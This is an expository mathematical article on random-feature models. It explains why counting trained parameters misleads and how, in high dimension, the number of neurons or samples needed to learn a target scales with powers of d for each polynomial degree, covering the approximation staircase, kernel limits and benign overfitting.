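# Training only the output layer of a two-layer network: what random-feature models say about counting parameters

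## What is a random-feature model, and what does it mean to count its parameters?

A random-feature model is a neural network with two layers of weights in which training adjusts only the output layer. The first-layer weights are chosen at random and stay fixed. Engineers have used such models in place of kernel methods, an older family of statistical techniques, to reduce computation. Theorists use them as simplified neural networks whose prediction error they can calculate.

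People who fit models to data have long tended to judge a model by comparing how many parameters it has (the numbers that training can adjust) with the number of training examples. Neural networks can have far more parameters than examples and still predict well, so something in this habit must be wrong, or at least badly stated. For random-feature models, unlike most networks, we can compute the error precisely enough to find out what.

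### Freezing the first layer

A two-layer network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + a_2 σ(w_2·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x).

Each of the N terms is a neuron. Neuron i multiplies the d entries of the input by its own d first-layer weights w_i, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. σ is often the ReLU, which returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. The output weight a_i sets how much the neuron contributes to the prediction.

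When training adjusts every weight, the w_i are hard to analyse because they are inside σ. Freezing them removes this difficulty because each σ(w_i·x) becomes a fixed function of the input, called a feature, which a computer can evaluate before training starts. The prediction is then a weighted sum of N features, and finding good output weights is linear regression, like predicting house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Here, the columns of the data table come from random neurons. With n training examples, this table, Φ, has n rows and N columns.

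If d = 100 and N = 1,000, the first layer has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 weights and the output layer has 1,000. Training adjusts only the output weights, which are 1,000 of the network's 101,000. The other 100,000 were drawn at random, independently of the data, so they give the model no freedom to adapt to it. The number of trained parameters, p, is therefore N = 1,000. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, call N the number of neurons because of the link to neural networks, but remark that "number of parameters" would be the better name.

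The frozen weights still cost something. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, put the work of making one prediction at order Nd, which here means about 100,000 multiplications. So p measures how many ways training can bend the model. It is a poor guide to memory or running time. (In the neural tangent model, a relative in which the first layer moves slightly, the count is p = Nd.)

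### Fitting the output weights

Suppose each training label is y = f*(x) + noise, where f* is the unknown target function. The training error is the average squared difference between prediction and label over the n examples. The test error is the same average over fresh inputs from the same source. Theorists usually leave out the noise in the fresh labels, since no predictor could remove it. Dividing the test error by the error of always predicting the mean gives a convenient scale, where 1 means the model is no better than a constant and 0 means it is perfect.

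The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. The approximation error is the smallest test error that any choice of output weights can reach. It depends on the target and the random first layer, and it remains even with unlimited data.

The standard way to choose the output weights is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ_j (y_j − f(x_j))² + λ (a_1² + … + a_N²).

The penalty, whose strength is λ, discourages large weights. The minimiser has a closed form, a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. Training therefore needs no search and cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. The closed form is also a large part of why exact results are possible, because it reduces the analysis to the behaviour of one random matrix.

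The limit of ridge regression as λ shrinks to zero depends on the shape of Φ. With fewer features than examples, there are n equations in fewer than n unknowns, and the limit is ordinary least squares, which generally leaves some training error. When N is at least n, there are enough unknowns to satisfy every equation. When N exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors do so, and the limit is the shortest of them, called the minimum-norm interpolator ("interpolator" because it passes through every training point). For instance, suppose the only training example has label 5 and two features with values 1 and 2, so the weights must satisfy a_1 + 2a_2 = 5. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit, with squared lengths 25, 10 and 5, and (1, 2) is the shortest of all possible solutions.

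One reason for this choice is that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm for neural networks, leads to the same solution without any explicit penalty. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) point out in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that gradient descent on a squared error ends at the solution closest to its starting point, which is the minimum-norm interpolator when the output weights start at zero. The point N = n, where exact fitting first becomes possible, is the interpolation threshold, and a model with p above n is overparametrised.

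The last definition concerns very wide networks. After scaling each feature by 1/√N, the ridge prediction depends on the features only through inner products between pairs of inputs:

K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i σ(w_i·x) σ(w_i·x′).

This is an average over N independent random neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed function K(x, x′) as N grows. K is a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs, and in the limit the method becomes kernel ridge regression. Its predictions have the form c_1 K(x, x_1) + … + c_n K(x, x_n), with one coefficient per training example. The predictions of a model with infinitely many parameters are therefore determined by n adjustable numbers, which is already a reason to distrust the raw parameter count. The law of large numbers does not establish how wide a network must be before its test error matches that of the limit, which Misiakiewicz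 and Montanari treat as a separate and harder question.

### Where the model came from

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the model to Radford Neal's 1996 work on neural networks with random weights. Its practical use began as a way to reduce the computation in kernel methods. These methods compare every training input with every other, so 100,000 examples require a matrix with ten billion entries. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Santosh Vempala in 2006, and Rahimi and Recht in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), approximated a kernel with a finite number of random features. With N = 1,000, the table Φ for the same data has a hundred million entries, a hundredth as many. Rahimi and Recht reported that fast linear methods on such features outperformed the best large-scale kernel machines of the day on classification and regression tasks.

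In a 2008 follow-up, the same two researchers proved an upper bound on the error of order 1/√N + 1/√n. The two terms are equal at N = n, so increasing the network's width N far beyond the sample size n improves this bound very little. Mei and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own theorem, but they note that the older result has limits. It is a worst-case upper bound, it excludes the squared error, and it requires every output weight to stay below a fixed size, which the fitted weights in Mei and colleagues' setting typically exceed.

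These early users aimed to keep N well below n. Interest in the opposite case grew after 2018, when Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that very wide networks, trained in a particular way, behave like kernel methods. A random-feature model with N above n then became a natural toy version of an overparametrised network.

### A sphere, powers of d, and polynomial degrees

Ghorbani and colleagues work with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and with first-layer weights spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1. With these radii, each coordinate of x and each w_i·x has mean square 1. Mei and colleagues prove a more abstract theorem, then apply it to the same sphere and to the hypercube, where every input coordinate is +1 or −1. Real images and texts are distributed very differently. But on the sphere no direction matters more than any other,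 so it is a useful baseline for what counting parameters can tell us when the inputs have no structure to exploit.

The theorems let n and N grow as powers of d because the older theory, which holds d fixed, is weak when d is large. It bounds the error by a multiple of n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β measures the smoothness of the target. For β = 2 and d = 100 the exponent is −4/104, so halving the bound takes 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as many examples, which is more data than anyone has. Ghorbani and colleagues note that modern problems typically have d of at least 100 and n between ten thousand and a hundred million, a range of d² to d⁴ when d = 100. They therefore ask what error is achievable when n, or N, is a given power of d. The network with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs has N = d^1.5. Their answers are exact only in the limit of large d, but they hold for each individual target, whereas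 most earlier lower bounds concerned the worst target in some class.

To state the answers, we need to split the target by polynomial degree. On the sphere, any function with a finite mean square is a sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and these parts are uncorrelated. The degree-k part is what the best polynomial approximation of degree k adds to the best one of degree k − 1, so it can differ from the degree-k terms in the function's formula. For example, the formula x_1³ has only a cubic term, but the function increases with x_1, and for large d its linear part accounts for about three fifths of its mean square.

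Because the parts are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up to the target's mean square, so each degree accounts for a share of the target. In one simulation, Mei and colleagues use a target with 40 per cent of its mean square in the linear part, 40 per cent in the quadratic, and 10 per cent each in the cubic and quartic. A model that perfectly captured the linear and quadratic parts and nothing else would have a test error of 0.2 on this target.

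Each part has its own number of independent components, meaning the number of coefficients needed to specify it. A linear function of 50 inputs has 50. For the quadratic part there are 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 squares and products of pairs, but on the sphere the squares always sum to the same constant, so one of them is redundant and 1,274 remain. On the hypercube the components are easier to picture, since they are just the products of k different coordinates. In both cases the number is close to d^k / k! when d is large. For d = 50:

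| Degree k | Components on the sphere | d^k / k! | Components on the hypercube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,274 | 1,250 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 22,050 | 20,833 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 291,550 | 260,417 | 230,300 |

Each extra degree multiplies the number of components by a factor of order d. An arbitrary quartic in 50 variables has 314,925 coefficients on the sphere, including those of its lower-degree parts.

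### Four rules about counting

With these numbers, we can separate four claims behind the habit of comparing parameters with samples. The claims are often made together, but each needs its own test.

Under the representation rule, p trained weights can capture at most about p independent components of a target. This is because varying N output weights produces a space of functions with at most N dimensions, which cannot contain a space with more. At d = 50, a model with N = 1,000 has enough dimensions for all 50 linear components but not for all 1,274 quadratic ones. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this reasoning parameter counting and also apply it to samples. Learning an arbitrary polynomial of degree k takes at least as many examples, in order of magnitude, as the polynomial has coefficients. The dimension argument gives only an upper limit, and whether random features come near it has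 to be proved, because most of their dimensions might go to functions unrelated to the target.

Under the fitting rule, a model can fit any n labels perfectly if p is at least n, but not if p is smaller. This is the school-algebra count of equations and unknowns, and it holds for random features as long as the columns of Φ do not happen to be redundant. For models in general, it can fail. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the example of a function that depends on only the first k of its p parameters. If k is less than n, an exact fit may not exist however large p is. They also note that some nonlinear models can fit n labels with fewer than n parameters, although such solutions tend to be fragile and hard to compute.

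The gap rule covers the other end of the scale, where n is much larger than p and the generalisation gap closes. In least squares with Gaussian features and p well below n, the expected gap is close to 2p/n times the variance that the features leave unexplained. With a hundred examples per parameter, the gap is about 2 per cent of that variance.

Finally, the classical overfitting warning is that a model with more parameters than samples will predict badly. Mei and colleagues describe this as what a naive count of parameters would suggest. The warning is based on the trade-off between bias and variance: a larger model can approximate the target more closely but is more sensitive to the particular sample, so the test error should first fall and then rise as p grows. At p = n the model can reproduce every label, including the noise. However, the fitting rule only guarantees that the model can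 fit the noise, not that doing so will make its predictions on new inputs bad. Above the threshold, how much the noise harms those predictions must depend on which of the infinitely many exact fits the training procedure selects.

### Two meanings of "generalise"

Researchers use "generalise" to mean either a small generalisation gap or a small test error. Confusing the two makes the four rules easy to misread, because the gap rule is only about the gap, while the overfitting warning is about test error.

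With d = 100 and N = 1,000 again, the model now has a million noise-free training examples. The target is the sum of the squares of the first 50 coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other 50, which is purely quadratic and is one of the test functions Ghorbani and colleagues use. There are a thousand examples per parameter, so by the least-squares estimate the training and test errors should agree to within about 0.002. Judged by the gap between those errors, the model generalises almost perfectly.

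The model has also learned very little. At d = 100 the quadratic part has 5,049 components. Since the random first layer has no preferred direction, its 1,000 features can capture on average at most 1,000/5,049 of the target, about 20 per cent, which leaves a test error of at least 0.8. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that in the large-d limit, when N is smaller than d² by a factor of some fixed power of d, the model does no better than a constant on any target without a linear part. In their simulations on this function, with d between 20 and 100, it did not beat the constant either. A million more examples would barely reduce the error, because nearly all of it is approximation error.

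At the other extreme, interpolators have zero training error, so the gap equals the test error. Their training error therefore doesn't show how well they predict.

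## With unlimited data, what can N trained output weights represent?

With unlimited data, least squares finds the best possible output weights, and the noise in the labels averages out. The test error that remains is the approximation error,

R(f*, W) = min over a of E[(f*(x) − a_1 σ(w_1·x) − … − a_N σ(w_N·x))²],

where W stands for the frozen first-layer weights and E for the average over inputs. The minimum runs over output weights of any size, so R is a floor under the test error, whatever penalty, loss function or training algorithm we use.

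### The theorem

Ghorbani and colleagues calculate this floor for large d. Split the target f* into f_≤ℓ, which collects its parts of degree up to ℓ, and f_>ℓ, which collects the rest, and write ‖f‖² for the mean square of a function f. The inputs and the first-layer weights are uniform on their spheres, as before. For any ε > 0, two statements then hold with probability approaching 1 as d grows:

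- (a) If N is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, then R(f*, W) lies within ε‖f*‖‖f_>ℓ‖ of R(f_≤ℓ, W) + ‖f_>ℓ‖².
- (b) If N grows faster than d^ℓ, and the activation function meets a condition that I leave for later in the section, then R(f_≤ℓ, W) is at most ε‖f_≤ℓ‖².

Part (a) shows that a model with fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) neurons cannot capture any of the target above degree ℓ, and part (b) shows that more than about d^ℓ neurons are enough to capture everything up to degree ℓ. When N lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), both parts apply, so the approximation error equals ‖f_>ℓ‖², the error of the best polynomial of degree ℓ, up to a term that becomes negligible relative to ‖f*‖².

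Take again the target from Mei and colleagues' simulation, which is 40 per cent linear, 40 per cent quadratic, and 10 per cent each cubic and quartic. In the large-d limit, the theorem gives these errors:

| Number of neurons N | Degrees captured | Approximation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below d | 0 | 1 |
| between d and d² | 0 and 1 | 0.6 |
| between d² and d³ | 0 to 2 | 0.2 |
| between d³ and d⁴ | 0 to 3 | 0.1 |
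| above d⁴ | 0 to 4 | 0 |

If we plot the error against log N / log d, we get a descending staircase. It is flat between whole numbers, and near each whole number k it drops by the target's share at degree k. Because the scale is logarithmic, moving one unit to the right at d = 100 means using a hundred times as many neurons. Increasing N from d^1.1 to d^1.9 takes us from about 160 neurons to about 6,300, but in the limit this does not reduce the error. *Overparametrized models* (Montanari, 2025) draws the same staircase for infinitely wide models, with the number of samples in place of N.

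The theorem does not cover the drops, where N is a constant multiple of d^k, but it applies close to them. Part (a) still holds if N is smaller than d^(ℓ+1) by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d, and for most fixed activation functions any growing factor is enough. Mei and colleagues later proved the same pattern for the hypercube.

### Each target, and not only the worst

The older worst-case bounds are as weak in the number of neurons as in the number of samples. V. E. Maiorov showed in 1999 that if the targets have smoothness r, the worst-case error of a two-layer network with N neurons is of order N^(−r/(d−1)), even when we choose both layers freely. For r = 2 and d = 100, going from one neuron to a million reduces this quantity by only 24 per cent. The bound also contains unspecified factors that depend on d. Francis Bach later proved sharper bounds for random features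 in high dimension, but his lower bounds also concern the worst target.

Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem lets us compute ‖f_>ℓ‖² for any particular target f* and read off the error. A worst-case lower bound is less informative, because the targets we care about may be easier than the worst one. If a target has most of its mean square above degree ℓ, then a model with fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) neurons will do badly on it, however smooth or simple the target looks.

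In the theorem, we fix the target before drawing the weights. A given network can still represent some functions with high-degree parts. For example, someone who has already seen the weights could choose the target σ(w_1·x). For a typical activation function, this target has parts of every degree, yet the model represents it exactly when a_1 = 1 and the other output weights are zero. The theorem implies that a target chosen without looking at the weights has almost no chance of being one of these exceptions.

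### What a single neuron contains

The proof begins by splitting each feature by degree, as we did with the target. The feature σ(w·x) depends on the input only through t = w·x, so we can expand it in Gegenbauer polynomials of t, which are uncorrelated with one another when x is uniform on the sphere. Up to scaling, the first four are 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3dt/(d + 2). The Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k in w·x lies entirely in the degree-k part of the function space.

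Each neuron therefore supplies a fixed mixture of a constant, a linear function, a quadratic function and so on. The activation function sets the proportions, and the direction of w determines the linear, quadratic and higher-degree functions in the mixture. Training the output weight can scale the whole mixture, but it cannot keep the quadratic part and discard the rest.

For large d, t is close to a standard normal variable and the Gegenbauer polynomials approach the better-known Hermite polynomials (1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on). This makes the proportions easy to calculate. For the plain ReLU, max(t, 0), and for the shifted ReLU that Ghorbani and colleagues use in their simulations, max(t − 0.5, 0), the mean square of a feature divides as follows:

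| Degree | Plain ReLU | Shifted ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31.8% | 18.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 5 and above | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Nearly a third of each shifted-ReLU feature is quadratic. A thousand such features still fail to fit a quadratic target in 100 dimensions because their quadratic parts point in the wrong directions.

### Why the high degrees stay out of reach

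Let B_k be the number of independent components at degree k. We can treat the degree-k part of a neuron as a vector in B_k dimensions. How much one vector can help approximate another depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which I will call their overlap.

For degree 1, the overlap of two neurons is cos φ, where φ is the angle between their weight vectors. For degree 2, it is (d cos²φ − 1)/(d − 1). For every degree k, the mean square of the overlap over random weights is 1/B_k, so overlaps shrink quickly as the degree rises. At d = 100, the cosine between two random weight vectors typically has magnitude about 0.1. Even a pair with a cosine of 0.2 has an overlap of only 0.03 in the quadratic parts and 0.002 in the cubic parts.

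If the arrows were exactly perpendicular, the share of a degree-k target that they capture would be the sum of their squared overlaps with it. A random arrow in B_k dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/B_k with any fixed target, so N of them would capture at most about N/B_k. For k = ℓ + 1, B_k is of order d^(ℓ+1), so the share is negligible if N is much smaller than that. It is smaller still at higher degrees, where B_k is larger.

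But the arrows are only nearly perpendicular, and N small overlaps can add up. Some combination of features might almost cancel, and with enormous output weights the small remainder could turn out to be useful. To deal with this possibility, Ghorbani and colleagues write the approximation error as

R(f*, W) = ‖f*‖² − Vᵀ U⁻¹ V.

Here V lists the average product of the target with each feature, and U is the N × N matrix of average products between pairs of features. A near-cancellation would give U a very small eigenvalue, which would make U⁻¹ large.

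U is a sum of matrices, one for each degree. The matrices for degrees up to ℓ have no negative eigenvalues, so they cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of U. For each higher degree, the matrix is a positive multiple of the table of overlaps, which has ones on the diagonal. The main technical step is to prove that these tables all approach the identity matrix when N is well below d^(ℓ+1). The smallest eigenvalue of U then stays away from zero on the relevant scale, and comparing it with the size of V shows that the captured share is at most of order N/B_(ℓ+1).

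The proof of this step raises the off-diagonal part of an overlap table to a high power and averages the trace. This gives a sum over closed walks from neuron to neuron, in which each hop contributes one overlap. When a walk visits a neuron only once, averaging over that neuron's direction removes it from the walk and leaves a factor of 1/B_k. Most walks shrink to a single point through these removals, each of which makes their contribution smaller. In the other walks, every remaining neuron has at least four hops attached to it, and there are too few of these walks to matter. For degrees 2ℓ + 3 and above, a cruder argument works because the sum of all the squared overlaps, about N²/B_k, goes to zero.

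### Why the low degrees come within reach

At d = 100, the polynomials of degree up to 2 form a space of 1 + 100 + 5,049 = 5,150 dimensions. If the activation function has components of degrees 0, 1 and 2, the low-degree parts of the random features will generally span this space once N reaches 5,150. Some choice of output weights will then reproduce the low-degree part of any target exactly.

This is not enough, because the same output weights also multiply the high-degree parts of the features. If the weights have to be large, those unwanted parts will be large too. With more neurons, many choices of weights produce the same polynomial, and we can look for one that is spread over many neurons so that the unwanted parts mostly cancel.

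The proof uses an explicit choice. With infinitely many neurons, we can write a target of degree k exactly as an average of α(w)σ(w·x) over all directions w. The function α is the target itself, evaluated at the weight vector after stretching it to the length of an input, and divided by a number λ_k that measures how strongly the activation function contains degree k. With N neurons, set a_i = α(w_i)/N. This replaces the full average by the average of a random sample, as in an opinion poll, so the expected squared error falls like 1/N. If s_k is the share of a feature's mean square at degree k, as in the table above, then Ghorbani and colleagues' bound on the average relative error for large d comes to

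B_k / (s_k N).

When N is much larger than d^k, this goes to zero, which gives part (b). The near-perpendicular arrows that made high-degree targets unreachable help here, because the high-degree parts of different neurons have little in common and average out. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe these parts as behaving like random noise in the features.

Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had already shown that a number of neurons polynomial in d, with an exponent proportional to ℓ, is enough to learn polynomials of degree ℓ. The exact exponent matters a lot in practice because, at d = 100 and ℓ = 2, d^ℓ is ten thousand neurons and d^(2ℓ) is a hundred million.

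### Which activation functions work

Part (a) only requires σ to have a finite mean square, as any bounded function does, and σ may even change with d. So we cannot avoid losing the high degrees by choosing a better activation function.

Part (b) needs a further condition on the activation function. If σ(t) = t², for example, every linear combination of features is a quadratic form, so no number of neurons will produce a linear or cubic function. An activation function that does not change with d must have nonzero Hermite coefficients for every degree from 0 to ℓ. The coefficient of degree k is the average of the product of σ(G) and the k-th Hermite polynomial at G, where G is a standard normal variable.

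The plain ReLU fails this condition at degree 3. We can write max(t, 0) as t/2 + |t|/2, a linear function plus an even one. Replacing x by −x leaves the even part unchanged but reverses the sign of every cubic part, so the feature has no cubic part. The same argument applies to degrees 5, 7 and so on. On a purely cubic target, the best output weights for plain ReLU features are therefore all zero, however many neurons there are. This problem does not arise for quadratic targets. A remark by Ghorbani and colleagues places the missing coefficients at the even degrees, but this appears to be a slip, since their own decomposition into a linear and an even function puts them at the odd degrees from 3 upwards.

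Shifting the ReLU breaks the symmetry. For max(t − u, 0) and k ≥ 2, the Hermite coefficient of degree k is the standard normal density at u times the Hermite polynomial of degree k − 2 at u, so it is zero only when u is a root of that polynomial. Zero is a root of every odd Hermite polynomial, which is why the plain ReLU has no terms of odd degree from 3 up. A shift of 1 would also be a poor choice, because 1 is a root of the degree-2 Hermite polynomial, t² − 1, and the degree-4 term would be missing. The shift of 0.5 avoids these roots, as does almost every other value.

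A nonzero coefficient can still be small. Only 2.5 per cent of a shifted-ReLU feature is cubic, and at d = 100 the cubic part of a target has 171,600 components. The bound B_k/(s_k N) therefore guarantees an error below 0.1 on a cubic target only at about 70 million neurons, although d³ is one million. This is an upper bound on the error, and the best output weights may do much better. The theorem is about powers of d, so we shouldn't read exact neuron counts from it.

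### A quadratic target in 100 dimensions

The previous section ended with a quadratic target, the squares of half the coordinates minus the squares of the other half. At d = 100, counting the 5,049 quadratic components showed that the average approximation error is at least 1 − N/5,049. For the shifted ReLU, we can now add an upper bound of about 17,000/N. Reducing the error to 0.1 therefore takes at least about 4,500 neurons, and 170,000 are certainly enough. This range includes d² = 10,000, but it is wide, and at d = 100 the error may fall gradually rather than in a sharp "step" of the staircase.

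Ghorbani and colleagues tested this target in simulations with d = 20, 30, 50 and 100, using the ReLU with a shift of 0.5. They fitted the output weights by least squares to noise-free samples, taking the minimum-norm solution when there were more weights than samples. They measured the error on 1,500 fresh inputs and averaged over 10 repetitions. The model did not beat the trivial constant predictor, even with more data.

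They qualify this slightly in an appendix. The error did fall slightly below that of the trivial predictor, but this effect vanishes once d is about 100 or more. Some effect of this kind is expected in low dimensions. At d = 20 the quadratic part has only 209 components, so even a small network can capture a noticeable fraction of them.

In the same appendix they repeat the experiment with ridge regression, using 240 neurons at d = 30 and 400 neurons at d = 50. Different penalties lowered a peak in the test error near n = N but made no difference when n was large. We should expect this if the obstacle is approximation error, since a penalty only changes which output weights the model chooses, and no choice approximates the target well. Counting dimensions alone shows that these two networks could have captured at most 52 and 31 per cent of the target.

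I think the simulations are good evidence for the flat part of the staircase, including at dimensions that occur in practice. They do not test the drop, because the networks, at least in the ridge experiment, had well under d² neurons. We have to rely on the proof for the drop.

### N weights against N polynomial terms

Random features come close to the representation rule's upper limit, at least in order of magnitude. They capture the degree-k components once N is well above d^k, and there are on the order of d^k such components. N random features therefore do about as well as N polynomial terms taken in order of degree.

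Random features are more predictable than polynomial terms, in that the number needed depends less on the particular target. Suppose we list uncorrelated polynomials in order of degree and keep the first N. Ghorbani and colleagues note that this method has the same staircase as random features for a "typical" target, meaning a function rotated at random before we try to learn it. The list can do far better on special targets. For example, the function x_1x_2 is a single term, so one weight is enough if that term is among the N we keep. Random features don't have this advantage because their directions are unrelated to the coordinate axes. They need about as many weights for x_1x_2 as for a quadratic function with thousands of unrelated coefficients.

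A target with a short formula and few coefficients can still need on the order of d² or d³ neurons. The number needed depends on the dimension of the whole space of polynomials of the target's degree, because the first layer was drawn without any information about where in that space the target lies.

With better directions, the same number of output weights can approximate a target much more accurately. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the cubic target Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i) at d = 30 and d = 50. They made each neuron depend on a single randomly chosen coordinate, with a random scale, and again fitted only the output weights. The test error was far below that of the trivial predictor. The cubic part has 22,050 components at d = 50, but this target is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so a number of neurons of order d can approximate it when they point along the axes. Choosing those directions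 required knowing the target. A network that trains its first layer may be able to find good directions from the data, and if the target is itself a single neuron, the network needs only one.

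## With unlimited width, how many samples are needed?

An infinitely wide network has no approximation error, provided the activation function has a component at every degree. The remaining test error comes from having too little data. As the number of samples n grows, this error follows the same staircase as before, with n in place of the number of neurons N.

### The kernel of an infinitely wide model

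As we saw, ridge regression on infinitely many random features is kernel ridge regression with the kernel

K(x, x′) = average over w of σ(w·x) σ(w·x′).

The weight vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating both inputs together leaves K unchanged. On the sphere, K therefore depends only on the angle θ between the two inputs. For the plain ReLU the average has a closed form,

K(x, x′) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

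which is 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

We can split the kernel by degree, just as we split the features:

K(x, x′) = κ_0 + κ_1 Q_1(x, x′) + κ_2 Q_2(x, x′) + …

Here Q_k is the degree-k overlap from the previous section, now between two inputs instead of two weight vectors. The number κ_k is the mean square of the degree-k part of a feature. For the plain ReLU, κ_0 is about 0.159, κ_1 is 0.25, κ_2 is 0.080, and all the higher degrees together add 0.011.

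The kernel divides κ_k equally among the B_k independent components of degree k, so each has weight ξ_k = κ_k/B_k, which is of order d^(−k). Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn components with larger weights, so it learns low degrees first.

### Below d^(ℓ+1) samples, nothing above degree ℓ

Recall that every prediction of a kernel method has the form c_1 K(x, x_1) + … + c_n K(x, x_n), where x_1, …, x_n are the training inputs. Suppose that someone who knows the target picks the coefficients c_j to make the test error as small as possible. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that even this error has a floor. Let R_K(f*) be the smallest achievable error on the target f*, and let n be at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. Then for any ε > 0, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, R_K(f*) lies within ε‖f*‖‖f_>ℓ‖ of

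R_K(f_≤ℓ) + ‖f_>ℓ‖².

The second term is the full mean square of the part of the target above degree ℓ. The result holds for every rotation-invariant kernel with a finite mean square. It also holds for every training procedure that minimises a loss on the labels plus a penalty on the kernel norm, because these procedures produce predictions of this form. Changing the loss, the penalty or the amount of label noise cannot lower the floor.

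The proof is very short. Write the kernel as K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d), and define w_j = x_j/√d and σ(t) = h(t/√d). Then

K(x, x_j) = h(x·x_j/d) = σ(w_j·x).

So a kernel prediction is the output of a random-feature model with n neurons. Its first-layer weights w_j are the rescaled training inputs, and its output weights are the c_j. The inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, so the w_j are uniform on the sphere of radius 1, as the theorem on N requires. The theorem also allows the activation function σ to change with d, as it does here. Replacing N with n in that theorem gives the result.

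This means that an infinitely wide network has only n useful neurons, whose directions are the training inputs. Only more data, not more width, adds directions. The representation rule therefore still limits the model, with n in place of p.

### Ridge regression reaches the floor

The floor assumes ideal coefficients, but in practice we have to estimate them from noisy labels. Ghorbani and colleagues show that kernel ridge regression still reaches this floor in the limit. Suppose n grows faster than d^ℓ log d but is at most of order d^(ℓ+1−δ), and the labels contain noise of variance τ². For a random-feature kernel with a fixed activation function, suppose also that the Hermite coefficients of degrees 0 to ℓ are all nonzero. Then for every penalty λ between 0 and a threshold λ*, the test error is within ε(‖f*‖² + τ²) of ‖f_>ℓ‖², with probability approaching 1.

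The threshold λ* is d^ℓ times the smallest of the weights ξ_0, …, ξ_ℓ, and it does not shrink to zero as d grows. For the plain ReLU with n between d and d², λ* is 0.25, half the kernel's value when its two inputs are identical.

The noise variance τ² does not appear in the limiting error, even when λ is arbitrarily close to zero and the model fits every noisy label almost exactly. Under the classical view of overfitting, such a model should predict badly.

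### The penalty built into the kernel

To see why it does not, we need the n × n matrix M of kernel values between training inputs. The ridge coefficients are c = (M + λI)⁻¹y. Split M into a part from degrees up to ℓ and a part from the higher degrees:

M = M_≤ℓ + M_>ℓ.

Each diagonal entry of M_>ℓ equals κ_>ℓ, the sum of κ_k over all degrees above ℓ. The other entries are small because random inputs barely overlap at these degrees. For the plain ReLU at d = 100 and ℓ = 1, the diagonal entries are about 0.09 and the others typically about 0.001. The proof for neurons showed that tables of such overlaps approach the identity matrix, and the same argument works for training inputs when n is well below d^(ℓ+1). So we have

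M + λI ≈ M_≤ℓ + (κ_>ℓ + λ)I.

The right-hand side is the matrix for ridge regression with a polynomial kernel of degree ℓ and a penalty of κ_>ℓ + λ. Setting the explicit penalty λ to zero still leaves κ_>ℓ, which comes from the high-degree part of the kernel.

The remaining regression problem is easy. A polynomial of degree ℓ has on the order of d^ℓ coefficients, far fewer than n, so the noise mostly averages out. The built-in penalty hardly shrinks the low-degree coefficients, because it stays bounded while the data's weight on each one, nξ_k, grows without limit.

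The model can still fit every label exactly because its predictions also have a high-degree part, which Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, describes as spiky. At a training input x_j, this part equals the difference between the label and the fitted polynomial. At a fresh input, which is nearly perpendicular to almost all the training inputs, the n spikes add up to almost nothing. The mean square of their sum over fresh inputs goes to zero when n is well below d^(ℓ+1). The model therefore fits the noise in places where a fresh input almost never falls, which researchers call benign overfitting.

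Ghorbani and colleagues also show that the training error is at most (λ/(λ + κ_>ℓ))² times the mean square of the labels. With κ_>ℓ = 0.09, this bound is about 1 per cent of the mean square at λ = 0.01 and about 54 per cent at λ = 0.25, although the limiting test error is the same at both penalties.

These are limits, and the harm at realistic sizes is not zero. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved an approximation to the test error that works at finite n and d. It starts from an effective penalty ν that solves

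n − λ/ν = Σ_k B_k ξ_k/(ξ_k + ν).

A component of degree k then keeps a fraction ξ_k/(ξ_k + ν) of its true size. If S is the sum of the squares of these fractions over all components, the noise adds τ²S/(n − S) to the test error.

For the plain ReLU kernel with d = 100, n = 1,000 and λ = 0, the solution is ν ≈ 0.000087. The model keeps 97 per cent of each linear component and 15 per cent of each quadratic one. S is about 213, so fitting the noise exactly adds 27 per cent of the noise variance to the test error, much less than the overfitting warning suggests. Ordinary least squares on the 100 raw coordinates would add about 11 per cent, but it can learn only linear functions.

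### A cubic function of one coordinate

Ghorbani and colleagues give the example target x_1³ − 3x_1, which depends on only one of the d coordinates. Subtracting 3x_1 removes almost all of the linear part of x_1³. At d = 100, less than 0.1 per cent of the target's mean square is linear, and the rest is cubic. In the limit, no rotation-invariant kernel method can predict this target better than a constant does unless n is at least about d³.

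Counting dimensions, as we did for neurons, gives a cruder bound that holds at any d. On average, training on n examples can capture at most a fraction n/B_3 of a cubic target. At d = 100, B_3 is 171,600, so training on 10,000 examples captures at most 6 per cent of the target on average, and reaching an average error of 0.1 requires at least 154,000 examples.

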